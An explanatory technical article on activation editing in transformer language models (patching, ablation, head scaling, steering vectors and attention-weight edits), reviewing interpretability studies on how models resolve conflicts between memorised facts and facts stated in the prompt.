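# Steering which of two conflicting facts a language model states by editing its activations

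## Two answers in one model, and ways to edit its activations

Activation editing techniques change what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They don't change its weights, the numbers fixed by training. These techniques can be used to choose which of two conflicting facts a model states. Most language models complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". If the prompt first says that the capital is London, the model could answer "London" or "Warsaw", and it is hard to predict which. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) bases its experiments on prompts of this kind.

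Warsaw is the memorised answer, which the model learned in training and gives when the prompt offers no alternative. London is the context answer, and the disagreement between them is a context-memory conflict. Which answer people want depends on the case. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. A model trained before the 2026 final has Argentina stored as world champions, and a prompt reporting Spain's win should override that. But if an attacker slips a false statement into a prompt, the model should still give its memorised answer.

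Both facts can also come from training. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models further on invented biographies, including pairs that differed in only one fact about a person, such as the university. A prompt like "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" then has two learned completions. This is called an intra-memory conflict, and it is harder to experiment on. In the Poland example, the experimenter can delete the sentence about London from the prompt and see what the same model computes without it, but nobody can delete a sentence from the weights that way. The prompt also contains neither answer, so the model can't copy one from it.

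### What decides the unedited answer

The answer a model would give without any edit depends first on how well it learned the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models conflicting prompts covering six kinds of fact. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53 between parameter count and the rate of memorised answers). Many of the models, but not all, also gave it more often when the question was about a frequently mentioned country, a pattern Yu and colleagues had already reported. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of memorised answers by about 13 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by about 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

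How the prompt presents the rival answer matters at least as much. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating it, the context answer became more probable in all 31 models, with a median increase of 0.19. Changing the wording of the question could have a larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, switching between a question-and-answer format and the opening "Of course, the capital of…" shifted the rate of memorised answers by 95 points, though the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 80.

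Larger commercial models show similar sensitivities. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five of them on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. With one contradicting sentence placed before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, these figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and all five models now resisted the contradiction more on popular facts than on obscure ones. Models told to rely only on the document gave its answer nearly 100% of the time, but when told to use their own knowledge, they gave the document's answer between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. This is a single researcher's study of one kind of fact, so the directions of the effects deserve more trust than their sizes. Still, the effects are large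 enough that a model's default preference should be reported together with the prompt, and an edit tuned on one template is tuned only to the preference the model shows under that template.

### From the residual stream to the logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. If h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the vector at some token position before layer ℓ, and F<sub>ℓ</sub> is what that layer computes, then

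h<sub>ℓ+1</sub> = h<sub>ℓ</sub> + F<sub>ℓ</sub>(h<sub>ℓ</sub>).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, so changing it at one layer changes the input to every later layer.

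A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions. Pythia-1.4b, one of the models that Yu and colleagues studied, has 24 layers of 16 heads each. At position i, a head assigns a weight a<sub>ij</sub> to each position j up to and including i, with the weights summing to one, and adds to the residual stream

Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub> W<sub>OV</sub>,

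where x<sub>j</sub> is the residual stream at position j and W<sub>OV</sub> is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. The attention weights settle where the head copies from; the matrix settles what it copies and in what form. In the Poland prompt, one head might put most of its weight on "London" and raise London's score, while another puts its weight on "Poland" and brings along what earlier layers have added there.

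The second part, the MLP layer (also called the feedforward layer), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a common reading of this as a lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second adds a stored vector for each pattern detected. Much earlier work locates learned facts in these layers and describes attention heads as carrying them from the subject's position to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them.

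At the end, a normalisation step rescales the final vector, and an output matrix turns it into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function makes them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Because the final vector is a sum, a logit is also a sum, if one treats the normalisation factor as fixed. Write u<sub>W</sub> and u<sub>L</sub> for the columns of the output matrix that belong to Warsaw and London. A component whose output is f then contributes

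f · (u<sub>W</sub> − u<sub>L</sub>)

to Warsaw's lead over London. That number is the component's direct effect. It omits whatever the component does by changing the input of later layers.

### Reading the layers in between

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though all the remaining layers added nothing:

LogitLens(h<sub>ℓ</sub>) = Norm(h<sub>ℓ</sub>) W<sub>U</sub>,

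with W<sub>U</sub> the output matrix. For a conflict, one can plot London's log-probability minus Warsaw's, layer by layer. Fouilhé and colleagues did this with 500 prompts per condition and found that the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network, in every model family.

The flat first half of such a plot is poor evidence that the conflict stays unresolved through those layers, because the logit lens is least reliable in early layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 for one prompt they ran through GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top-ranked token was often the input token. The logit lens also systematically favours some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its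 average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by less than a hundredth of a bit. These problems arise partly because layers represent the same information differently, and the output matrix fits only the last layer.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small linear translation for each layer so that its reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Even so, early readings contain little about the particular question. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens and found that over 75% of Pythia-6.9B's top guesses after the first layer came from the ten most common tokens in the language, and that later layers changed nearly 80% of those guesses.

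The logit lens has a second limit, which better decoding does not remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the method correlational because it can show that London is decodable at layer 15 without showing that anything later in the model depends on it. Testing for that dependence requires changing the activation and observing the effect.

### Five kinds of edit

Below, a is the output of one component, such as an attention head, at one token position, and h is the whole residual stream at a position.

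**Patching (a → a′).** Patching replaces a component's activation a with a′, the value the same component computed in a different run. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as two prompts and three runs. The first run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", gives Paris, and the experimenter saves its activations. The second, on "The Colosseum is in", gives Rome. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run, and the experimenter checks whether the output moves towards Paris. For Poland, the pair could be a prompt asserting London and a prompt asserting Warsaw.

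Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce London without the other, corrupting just one changes nothing, so each looks dispensable. When the model needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect, and each looks useless. Both tests measure only the effects of whatever differed between the two prompts.

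A subtler gap opens when researchers patch one component at a time and then reason about several together. Say head A feeds head B, and summarise each output by a single number, a and b. Patching A lets B recompute, and in the simplest case b then follows a straight line, b = ma + c. Patching B leaves a at its ordinary value a<sub>0</sub>. Every state the experimenter has seen therefore lies on one of two lines, and the product

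(a − a<sub>0</sub>)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both. One can add any multiple of that product to a theory of how the heads set the answer, and the theory will fit the single patches exactly as well as before. It will predict something different when both heads change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove this and more general results for idealised connections, and then run the missing combinations on a well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small. There the downstream head's effect hardly depended on the upstream one: it changed by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. So effects measured one at a time can carry over, but somebody has to check. (Path patching, a more selective variant, lets a patch act only along chosen connections.)

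**Ablation (a → 0)** is patching with zero as the new value, to test whether the model needs the component. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since the component may never output anything close to it normally, and later layers may depend on its usual average. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the component's average output over a dataset a slightly more principled replacement, but generally prefer ordinary patching to either. If the answer changes, either the component mattered or the unusual value disrupted later layers. If the answer stays the same, the component may still have mattered, because another one may have compensated for its loss.

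**Scaling** replaces a component's output vector a with αa. Setting α = 1 changes nothing, α = 0 ablates the component, α = 2 doubles the vector it adds, and a negative α reverses the vector's direction. Yu and colleagues used this edit on single heads. Varying α gives a curve, whereas ablation gives one point, and a smooth curve is more convincing than a single change of answer. But a head scaled by 5 or −1 produces an output that it would not have produced for that prompt in the unedited model. Success therefore shows that scaling the head can change the answer, without showing that the model ordinarily settles such conflicts through that head.

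**Adding a vector** changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is a steering vector, fixed in advance and the same for every prompt, and α is the steering strength. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) applies this edit at one layer and at the last token of the prompt, with positive α favouring the memorised answer and negative α favouring the context answer. A successful edit shows that moving the residual stream along v is enough to change the output, but not that the unedited model moves along v when it selects an answer. Clean separation between two groups of activations also doesn't guarantee control. According to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), directions that discriminate very well between two behaviours may induce the opposite behaviour when added, so the sign of α needs testing too.

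**Swapping one coordinate.** This edit changes an activation h to h + (z′ − z)s, where s is a direction of length 1 and z = s · h is the activation's position along it. It replaces z with a new coordinate z′, which can come from another run or be a chosen constant. The dot product of the edited vector with s is z + (z′ − z) = z′, and everything perpendicular to s stays the same. Ferrando and colleagues present the version with z′ from another run as patching confined to a single dimension. Unlike a steering vector, the swap adjusts to its input, so an activation already at z′ does not move. If swapping one coordinate changes the answer, that is a far more specific finding than if replacing the whole vector does. But the finding can still be misleading. Kadu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that patches of this sort can act through pathways that are dormant in the unedited model.

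### A toy calculation

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that after the prompt about Poland, London's logit exceeds Warsaw's by 0.6. Considering only these two tokens, London's share of their joint probability is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.6</sup>) ≈ 0.65.

Now suppose one attention head has a direct effect of 1.4 in Warsaw's favour. London leads despite this head, and would lead by 2.0 without it. If nothing downstream reacts, multiplying the head's output by α gives London a lead of 2.0 − 1.4α.

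| α | London's lead in logits | London's share |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0 (ablation) | 2.0 | 88% |
| 1 (no edit) | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 31% |

Doubling the head is enough to make Warsaw the likelier answer, and the switch comes at α ≈ 1.43.

In a real model, later layers usually do react, because the edited vector is part of their input. Later heads compute their attention weights from it, and later MLP layers detect their patterns in it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) finds that ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate, and that some late MLP layers make the currently most likely token less likely. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure the compensation for single heads as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, removing a head with a direct effect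 of 0.5 lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. Across ordinary text, they found that the repair was partial and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and was sometimes larger than the original effect.

Some self-repair involves no later head or MLP layer. Removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. This part is fairly harmless for a choice between two answers, because the final rescaling divides both logits by the same number. Apart from the effect of small bias terms, this changes the size of London's lead but can't reverse it, whereas compensation by later heads and MLP layers can.

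Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70% for the compensation measured in *The Hydra Effect*. With that much compensation in the toy example, ablating the head would raise London's lead by 0.42 instead of the 1.4 expected from the direct effect alone, and London's share would rise to 73% instead of 88%. The compensation was measured after removal, and later layers might respond differently to doubling a head. Doubling the head adds a push of 1.4 against London's lead of 0.6, so London stays in front if later layers cancel more than about 57% of that push. This is why experimenters choose α by trying values on sample questions instead of calculating it.

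### Measuring a change of answer

The most direct measure is the flip rate, the share of test items on which an edit changes the stated answer to the requested one. Pham and colleagues report it as the steering success rate. It reflects what a user would notice, but it is coarse. In the toy example, an edit that cuts London's lead from 0.6 to 0.1 doesn't count as a flip, but a smaller change from 0.1 to −0.1 does.

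The logit difference between the two answers registers both. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the common measures, because contributions to the residual stream add up in logits but not in probabilities. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the token started. However, an edit that merely damages the model also tends to shrink the logit difference, by moving both answers' logits towards those of other tokens, so it helps to check each answer's own logit as well.

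Studies that let the model write freely have to classify which answer each output gives. Exact match accepts an output only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, so "It is Warsaw" fails when the reference is "Warsaw". Looser rules look for the answer anywhere in the output, so they also need a rule for outputs that contain both answers. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* searches the first 256 tokens and sorts each output into memorised answer only, context answer only, both, or neither. Its two headline rates are the memorised-only and context-only outputs, each as a share of all items.

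The choice of denominator for the rate can matter more than the matching rule. Most experiments keep only items for which the model gives the memorised answer when the prompt contains no rival, because models fail to recall many facts even without a conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, without any conflict, the Pythia models got from 13% of facts right at the smallest size to 53% at the largest. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters scored zero on book authors, so when one of them repeats a false author from the prompt, there is no memorised answer for it to conflict with.

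The filter changes the flip rate, so rates from two studies are comparable only if their filters are. In another invented example, the model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. When the prompt contains a conflicting answer, the model gives the context answer on 450 of those 600 and the memorised answer on 150. An edit towards memory then flips 270 of the 450. The flip rate is 60% among known items where the context answer had won, 45% among all known items, and 27% among all questions. The 60% would be the same even if the edit had ruined all 150 answers that already matched memory. Known facts also tend to be well learned, which makes the context less likely to override them, so an edit towards the context answer may work less well on a filtered set than on obscure questions.

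### Weights, prompts and decoding

Other methods can also change which answer the model gives. Fine-tuning and knowledge editing alter the weights, so their effect persists across all later prompts until it is undone. Prompting changes only the model's input. Jeripity Venkata found that a plain instruction about which source to use can change the answer substantially, though the size of the effect varies widely between models. Changes to decoding alter only how the program picks a token from the final logits. An activation edit lasts for a single run and can target one head or one direction, which makes it useful for testing explanations as well as for control. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can use it only on models whose weights are public.

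## Rescaling one attention head on world capitals

In 2023, Yu and colleagues multiplied the output of one attention head in a language model by a constant, which changed the capital city the model named. They worked mainly with Pythia-1.4b, a small model whose weights and training data are public. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others and put every pair into the template "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". This gave 62,992 prompts. The model answered in a full sentence, which in this example counted as the context answer if it contained "London" and as the memorised answer if it contained "Warsaw".

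Without any edit, Pythia-1.4b gave the context answer on 26% of the prompts, the memorised answer on 43%, and neither on about 31%. An edit can therefore raise the rate of context answers a good deal without replacing any memorised answers.

### Frequency in the training data

Pythia's training text, the Pile, contains 210 million documents. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and capital appears in it, then sorted the prompts into ten bins from rarest to most frequent. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave the memorised answer, as one would expect if it had learned those capitals better. The model was also more likely to repeat a false capital that appeared rarely, such as Palikir, than one that appeared often, such as Beijing, regardless of the country's frequency. The paper gives no mechanism for this. As model size rose to 2.8 billion parameters,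 memorised answers increased first for frequent countries and then for rarer ones.

In the later reproduction by Fouilhé and colleagues, Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised answer on 10.8% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 67.1% of prompts about the most frequent tenth. They estimated frequency from a general word list instead of the Pile. The effect of country frequency met their criterion in 17 of 31 models but was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare capitals well, or that the word list is a poor guide to Qwen's training data. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorised answer on less than 3% of prompts in every bin, which left hardly any variation for frequency to explain. Qwen3-32B is a better counterexample because its rate was higher, between 9% and 16%.

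### Scoring each head

Yu and colleagues used head attribution to find which of Pythia-1.4b's 384 attention heads influence which city the model states. This method computes each head's direct effect on the difference between the two cities' scores.

Each of the 16 heads in a layer first produces a short vector r<sub>i</sub>, one-sixteenth as long as the residual stream vector. The layer joins the 16 vectors end to end and multiplies the result by its own output matrix, W<sub>O</sub>. If one cuts W<sub>O</sub> into 16 slices, one per head, the same product becomes a sum:

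[r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, …, r<sub>16</sub>] W<sub>O</sub> = r<sub>1</sub>W<sub>O</sub><sup>1</sup> + r<sub>2</sub>W<sub>O</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + r<sub>16</sub>W<sub>O</sub><sup>16</sup>.

The term r<sub>i</sub>W<sub>O</sub><sup>i</sup> is what head i alone adds to the residual stream. Projecting it through the unembedding matrix (the model's final output matrix, W<sub>U</sub>) and subtracting London's score from Warsaw's gives the head's direct effect:

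d<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub>W<sub>O</sub><sup>i</sup> · (u<sub>W</sub> − u<sub>L</sub>).

A positive d<sub>i</sub> means the head favours Warsaw. The head in the toy calculation above had a d of 1.4. Yu and colleagues took the logit difference from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which used it to find the heads in GPT-2 small that supply a person's name.

The scores are only good enough to make a shortlist, because they can mislead in both directions. A head may score highly even though later heads erase its output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which six of the eight heads in one layer write in the opposite direction to an earlier head, leaving only about 12% of that head's output. A head may also score zero and still matter. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics,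 some late heads in a Gemma model had no direct effect, yet removing them changed the lead between two answers through later MLP layers. The causal evidence in Yu and colleagues' study comes from scaling the shortlisted heads and checking whether the answers changed.

### Choosing a head and a multiplier

For this they sampled 200 prompts: 100 on which the model had given the context answer and 100 on which it had given the memorised answer, spread evenly over the frequency bins. They ran head attribution in batches of five and looked for heads that favoured the same kind of answer throughout. Many heads varied from batch to batch. They then multiplied each candidate's value vectors by a range of values of α, on the same 200 prompts, and kept the head and the α that changed the most answers in the intended direction. (A head's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so scaling them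 all by α scales the output by α.)

This procedure picked one memory head, 15.7 (layer 15, head 7), and one in-context head, which the paper numbers 19.14, 19.12 or 19.4 in different places. The most effective edit multiplied the memory head by −0.7, which changed 86% of the memorised answers on the tuning prompts to context answers.

A multiplier of −0.7 reverses the head's contribution. If the head normally adds d to Warsaw's lead, it now subtracts 0.7d, so the lead falls by 1.7d, compared with d under ablation. The exact multiplier is slightly uncertain, since the appendix labels its plots for head 15.7 with −1.5 and gives −0.7 for a different head.

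That other head, 11.11, was found using a different sample of prompts and had a similar effect. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that 15.7 isn't the only head that can do this. They also repeated the search in Pythia-2.8b and GPT2-xl and picked one memory head in each model, with multipliers of −2.8 and −6.8 in the appendix plots. Both multipliers are much further from normal operation than −0.7.

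### From 26% to 86%

Yu and colleagues then applied the edit to all 62,992 prompts. The share of context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the abstract), and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

Context answers thus gained 60 percentage points while memorised answers lost 39. The other 21 points came from prompts on which the unedited model had named neither city. According to the appendix, 77% of those outputs just repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". With the edit, the model answered that prompt with "The capital of Antigua and Barbuda is Tirana", the false capital it had been given. The appendix says that 83% of these repetitive outputs turned into memorised answers, but it must mean context answers, because that 83% would be about 20% of all prompts, and only 4% of all prompts produced the memorised answer after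 the edit.

The edit changed the form of the answers as much as it changed the cities. Before the edit, 7,961 outputs began with "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of these gave the context answer. Those context answers account for nearly all of the 86.2%. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that turning the head down makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, but they left this for further experiments.

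This leaves some doubt about what the edit acted on. It may have mainly changed how the sentence began, which then led to the city, since an output that starts by repeating the prompt's false statement is likely to repeat the rest of it. Rephrasing the question for Qwen3-14B showed that wording can have a strong enough effect in another model. One could check by forcing the same opening words with and without the edit and comparing the logits of the two cities.

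The edit also removed the frequency effects. With the memory head at its negative setting, the rates of both answers were roughly flat from the rarest bin to the most frequent. This is partly because the rate of memorised answers averaged 4% and so couldn't vary much, but it also means the edit worked on well-known countries, where the memorised answer had been hardest to displace. Scaling up the in-context head did not have the same effect. It raised context answers by only 12 points, lowered memorised ones by about 20, and made little difference when the false capital was a famous city.

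### The weaker direction

Shifting the model back towards memorised answers was much harder. Scaling up the memory head raised their share from 43% to about 50%, and using a negative multiplier on the in-context head also gave only a small gain. Such a shift would help against false statements planted in a prompt, one of the uses Yu and colleagues had in mind.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that models of Pythia-1.4b's size and above could name at least 85% of capitals when the prompt contained no false one, so ignorance doesn't explain the low ceiling. Yu and colleagues guess that the MLP layers are responsible, though they didn't test this by editing those layers. If the MLP layers store much of what the model knows about Poland, amplifying a head that carries some of it to the end of the prompt may not be enough. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, used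 a different kind of edit and also found copying easier to induce than recall.

### Failure outside geography

Yu and colleagues also tested the heads on other subjects, using CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about many kinds of fact. One prompt reads "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". They kept only items that the model got right without the false statement, and reused the heads and multipliers from the capitals experiment.

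The edit failed. Turning down the memory head should have made the context answer more common, but both the context answer and the memorised answer became less common, and more outputs were invalid, matching neither. Measuring only the drop in memorised answers would have made the edit look partly successful.

Yu and colleagues suspected that head 15.7 deals with one kind of knowledge, and they examined its weights for signs of this. A singular value decomposition breaks the head's matrix W<sub>OV</sub> into separate channels, so that for an input x

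xW<sub>OV</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> s<sub>k</sub> (x · p<sub>k</sub>) q<sub>k</sub>.

Channel k measures how far x points along p<sub>k</sub>, multiplies that by a fixed strength s<sub>k</sub>, and writes the result along the direction q<sub>k</sub>. Passing q<sub>k</sub> through the unembedding matrix shows which tokens that channel promotes most. In head 15.7, one channel promotes "Italian", "Italy", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples", and another promotes "Japan", "Singapore", "Taiwan" and "Tokyo". The in-context head's channels promote mostly punctuation and word fragments.

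Yu and colleagues judged these lists by eye, and many of the memory head's channels are less coherent, containing strings of initials or, in one case, "eggs" and "Jets". But other evidence makes a head specialised in geography plausible. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 small that is inactive on other tasks and whose weights turn a country's name into capital cities.

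The results fit together fairly well if head 15.7 mostly supplies places associated with a country. Reversing the head on the Poland prompt subtracts from Warsaw's score, so the model answers London, which it can copy from the prompt. On the Apple prompt, the head has little relevant knowledge to subtract, so reversing it mainly adds noise and makes both answers less likely. Head 11.11 complicates this account because it had a similar effect on capitals but its channels were less interpretable.

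The CounterFact test changed the prompt format as well as the subject matter. Its prompts are unfinished sentences, but the multiplier had been tuned on questions, so the format may explain some of the failure. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a reproduction, supports the subject-matter explanation because the effects of heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B depended strongly on the type of answer.

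Head 15.7 is not a general switch between memory and context, which would restore memorised answers when turned up and would work on computer chips as well as on capitals. Yu and colleagues describe the heads they found as specific to a domain and not tied to any abstract notion of truth. Even among capitals, a head's role may depend on how the prompt states the false answer. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that two of the four strongest context heads in a Gemma model had the opposite effect when a persuasive paragraph replaced the single false sentence.

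## Strengthening a few attention weights, and three attempts to reproduce it

Yu and colleagues could make a model repeat a false capital but had little success making it ignore one. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger shift towards memorised answers from a much smaller edit, which changes two attention weights in one model and three in another.

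Their prompts come from CounterFact, the dataset on which the capitals edit had failed. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the memorised answer is "Apple" and the context answer is "Google". Both answers are single tokens, so they only had to check the model's top choice for the next token. They used 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small (117 million parameters, 12 layers of 12 heads) and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B (32 layers of 32 heads). According to the paper, each set contained only facts that the model got right without the "Redefine" sentence.

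Without any edit, GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer on 4% of its prompts and Pythia-6.9B on 30%. The models gave it more often when the two answers were similar in meaning, and Pythia's rate reached almost 45% for the most similar pairs.

### Editing one attention weight

In each chosen head, Ortu and colleagues changed only the attention weight that the last token of the prompt (position N) gives to the false word (position c):

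a<sub>Nc</sub> → α a<sub>Nc</sub>.

They did this after the softmax, the step that makes the weights at each position sum to one. Before the softmax, raising one weight would have lowered all the others. Afterwards the others stay as they were, and the head's output becomes

Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>Nj</sub> x<sub>j</sub> W<sub>OV</sub> + (α − 1) a<sub>Nc</sub> x<sub>c</sub> W<sub>OV</sub>.

The first part is the head's ordinary output. With α = 5, the second part adds four more copies of whatever the head already takes from "Google". Scaling the whole head, as in the capitals experiment, would also multiply what it takes from "iPhone" and every other word. The narrower edit still produces abnormal activations because it can raise an attention weight above 1, which is the maximum without the edit. For example, a weight of 0.6 on "Google" becomes 3.

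Ortu and colleagues chose the heads by computing each one's direct effect on Google's lead over Apple. A few heads had much larger effects than the rest. In GPT-2 small, the heads that most favoured the context answer included 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the memorised answer, supplying 33% and 37% of the network's total effect against the context answer. For Pythia-6.9B they picked heads 17.28, 20.18 and 21.8. They tried multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 gave the most memorised answers in both models.

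With that multiplier, the share of memorised answers rose from 4% to about 50% in GPT-2 small and from 30% to about 50% in Pythia-6.9B. Removing the two GPT-2 heads cut that model's share from 4.13% to 0.65%. The edit changes only two of the paper's total of 33,264 attention weights in GPT-2 small and three of 270,848 in Pythia. Those totals include every head at every position, however, and the first five layers of GPT-2 small contribute almost nothing to the choice between the answers, so most of the other weights were never serious candidates for editing.

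Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour "Apple", the memorised answer, only by lowering the logit of "Google". Like the heads that favour "Google", they attend mainly to "Google" rather than "iPhone". They lower its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the network, while their contribution to the logit of "Apple" is below the average for their layers.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text, which usually contains no planted falsehood. They found that it mostly lowers the logits of words the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", which has just appeared in the prompt. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression, and it does not depend on whether the repeated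 word would be true.

They first looked for this behaviour in the head's weights. For each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, they computed what the head would write if it attended to that token alone. In 84.7% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They then computed which token the head would attend to when the model was predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was that same token. They also checked real text, because both calculations use idealised inputs. In 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed.

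To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they built a stripped-down version of it. This version kept the head's attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered likeliest to come next, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They replaced everything else with averages. The share explained is

1 − D<sub>stripped</sub> / D<sub>removed</sub>,

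where D<sub>stripped</sub> measures how far the model's predictions move from normal with the stripped-down head, and D<sub>removed</sub> how far they move when an average replaces the head's entire direct effect. (The measure of distance is the KL divergence.) A perfect account would score 100%, and this one scored 76.9%.

Copy suppression can also work against the correct answer. If a prompt says that John and Mary went shopping and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "John". Three earlier heads copy "John" to the end of the prompt, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 then lower its score, though not by enough to change the model's top choice. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three copying heads, the two suppressing heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair in that experiment.

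Head 10.7 also affects head 11.10. Once 10.7 has lowered a word's score, the model predicts that word less strongly at the start of layer 11, so 11.10 tends to suppress it less. This probably weakens the iPhone edit. Multiplying both attention weights by 5 should lower Google's logit by a further 4 × (1.13 + 1.05) ≈ 8.7, if all of the heads' effect comes from that word and nothing later in the model changes in response. But if strengthening 10.7 makes 11.10 attend less to "Google", the second multiplication starts from a smaller weight and lowers the logit by less.

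McDougall and colleagues saw weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traces how it develops in those models, again using sentences about names. About 2,000 steps into training, Pythia-160M chose the correct name over the repeated one only 32% of the time. At that point, the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave that name less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later this had risen to 85%, and the model was recovering. Putting the finished head's weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the early model's preference for the correct name and the finished model's. The same experiment in two larger Pythia models closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

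This order fits one explanation that McDougall and colleagues suggested, that suppressing heads form to correct crude copying by other heads. It doesn't prove that explanation, and Dahiya and Blondin say they can't explain why copying comes first. But the task involves no stored facts, so such heads can be useful to a model even without a conflict between memory and context.

### Other prompts and a newer model

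Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, tried to reproduce the iPhone experiment and found that only 5,179 of its 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met the stated filter. On the other 4,821, the model's top answer was not the true one even without the false sentence, so there was no sign that it knew the fact. In the Pythia set, 9,137 prompts were valid.

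They pooled the two sets and filtered them again for each model, also dropping prompts on which the unedited model gave neither answer. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B. They reproduced the main findings. The same few heads had the most influence, they attended to the false word, and the ones favouring memory worked by lowering that word's score. In GPT-2 small, multiplying the two weights by 5 raised the share of memorised answers from 5% to 46%, close to the original result.

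They then replaced "Redefine" with other opening words. The shares below exclude prompts on which GPT-2 small gave neither of the two answers.

| Opening word | Memorised answers, unedited | Memorised answers, both weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% |

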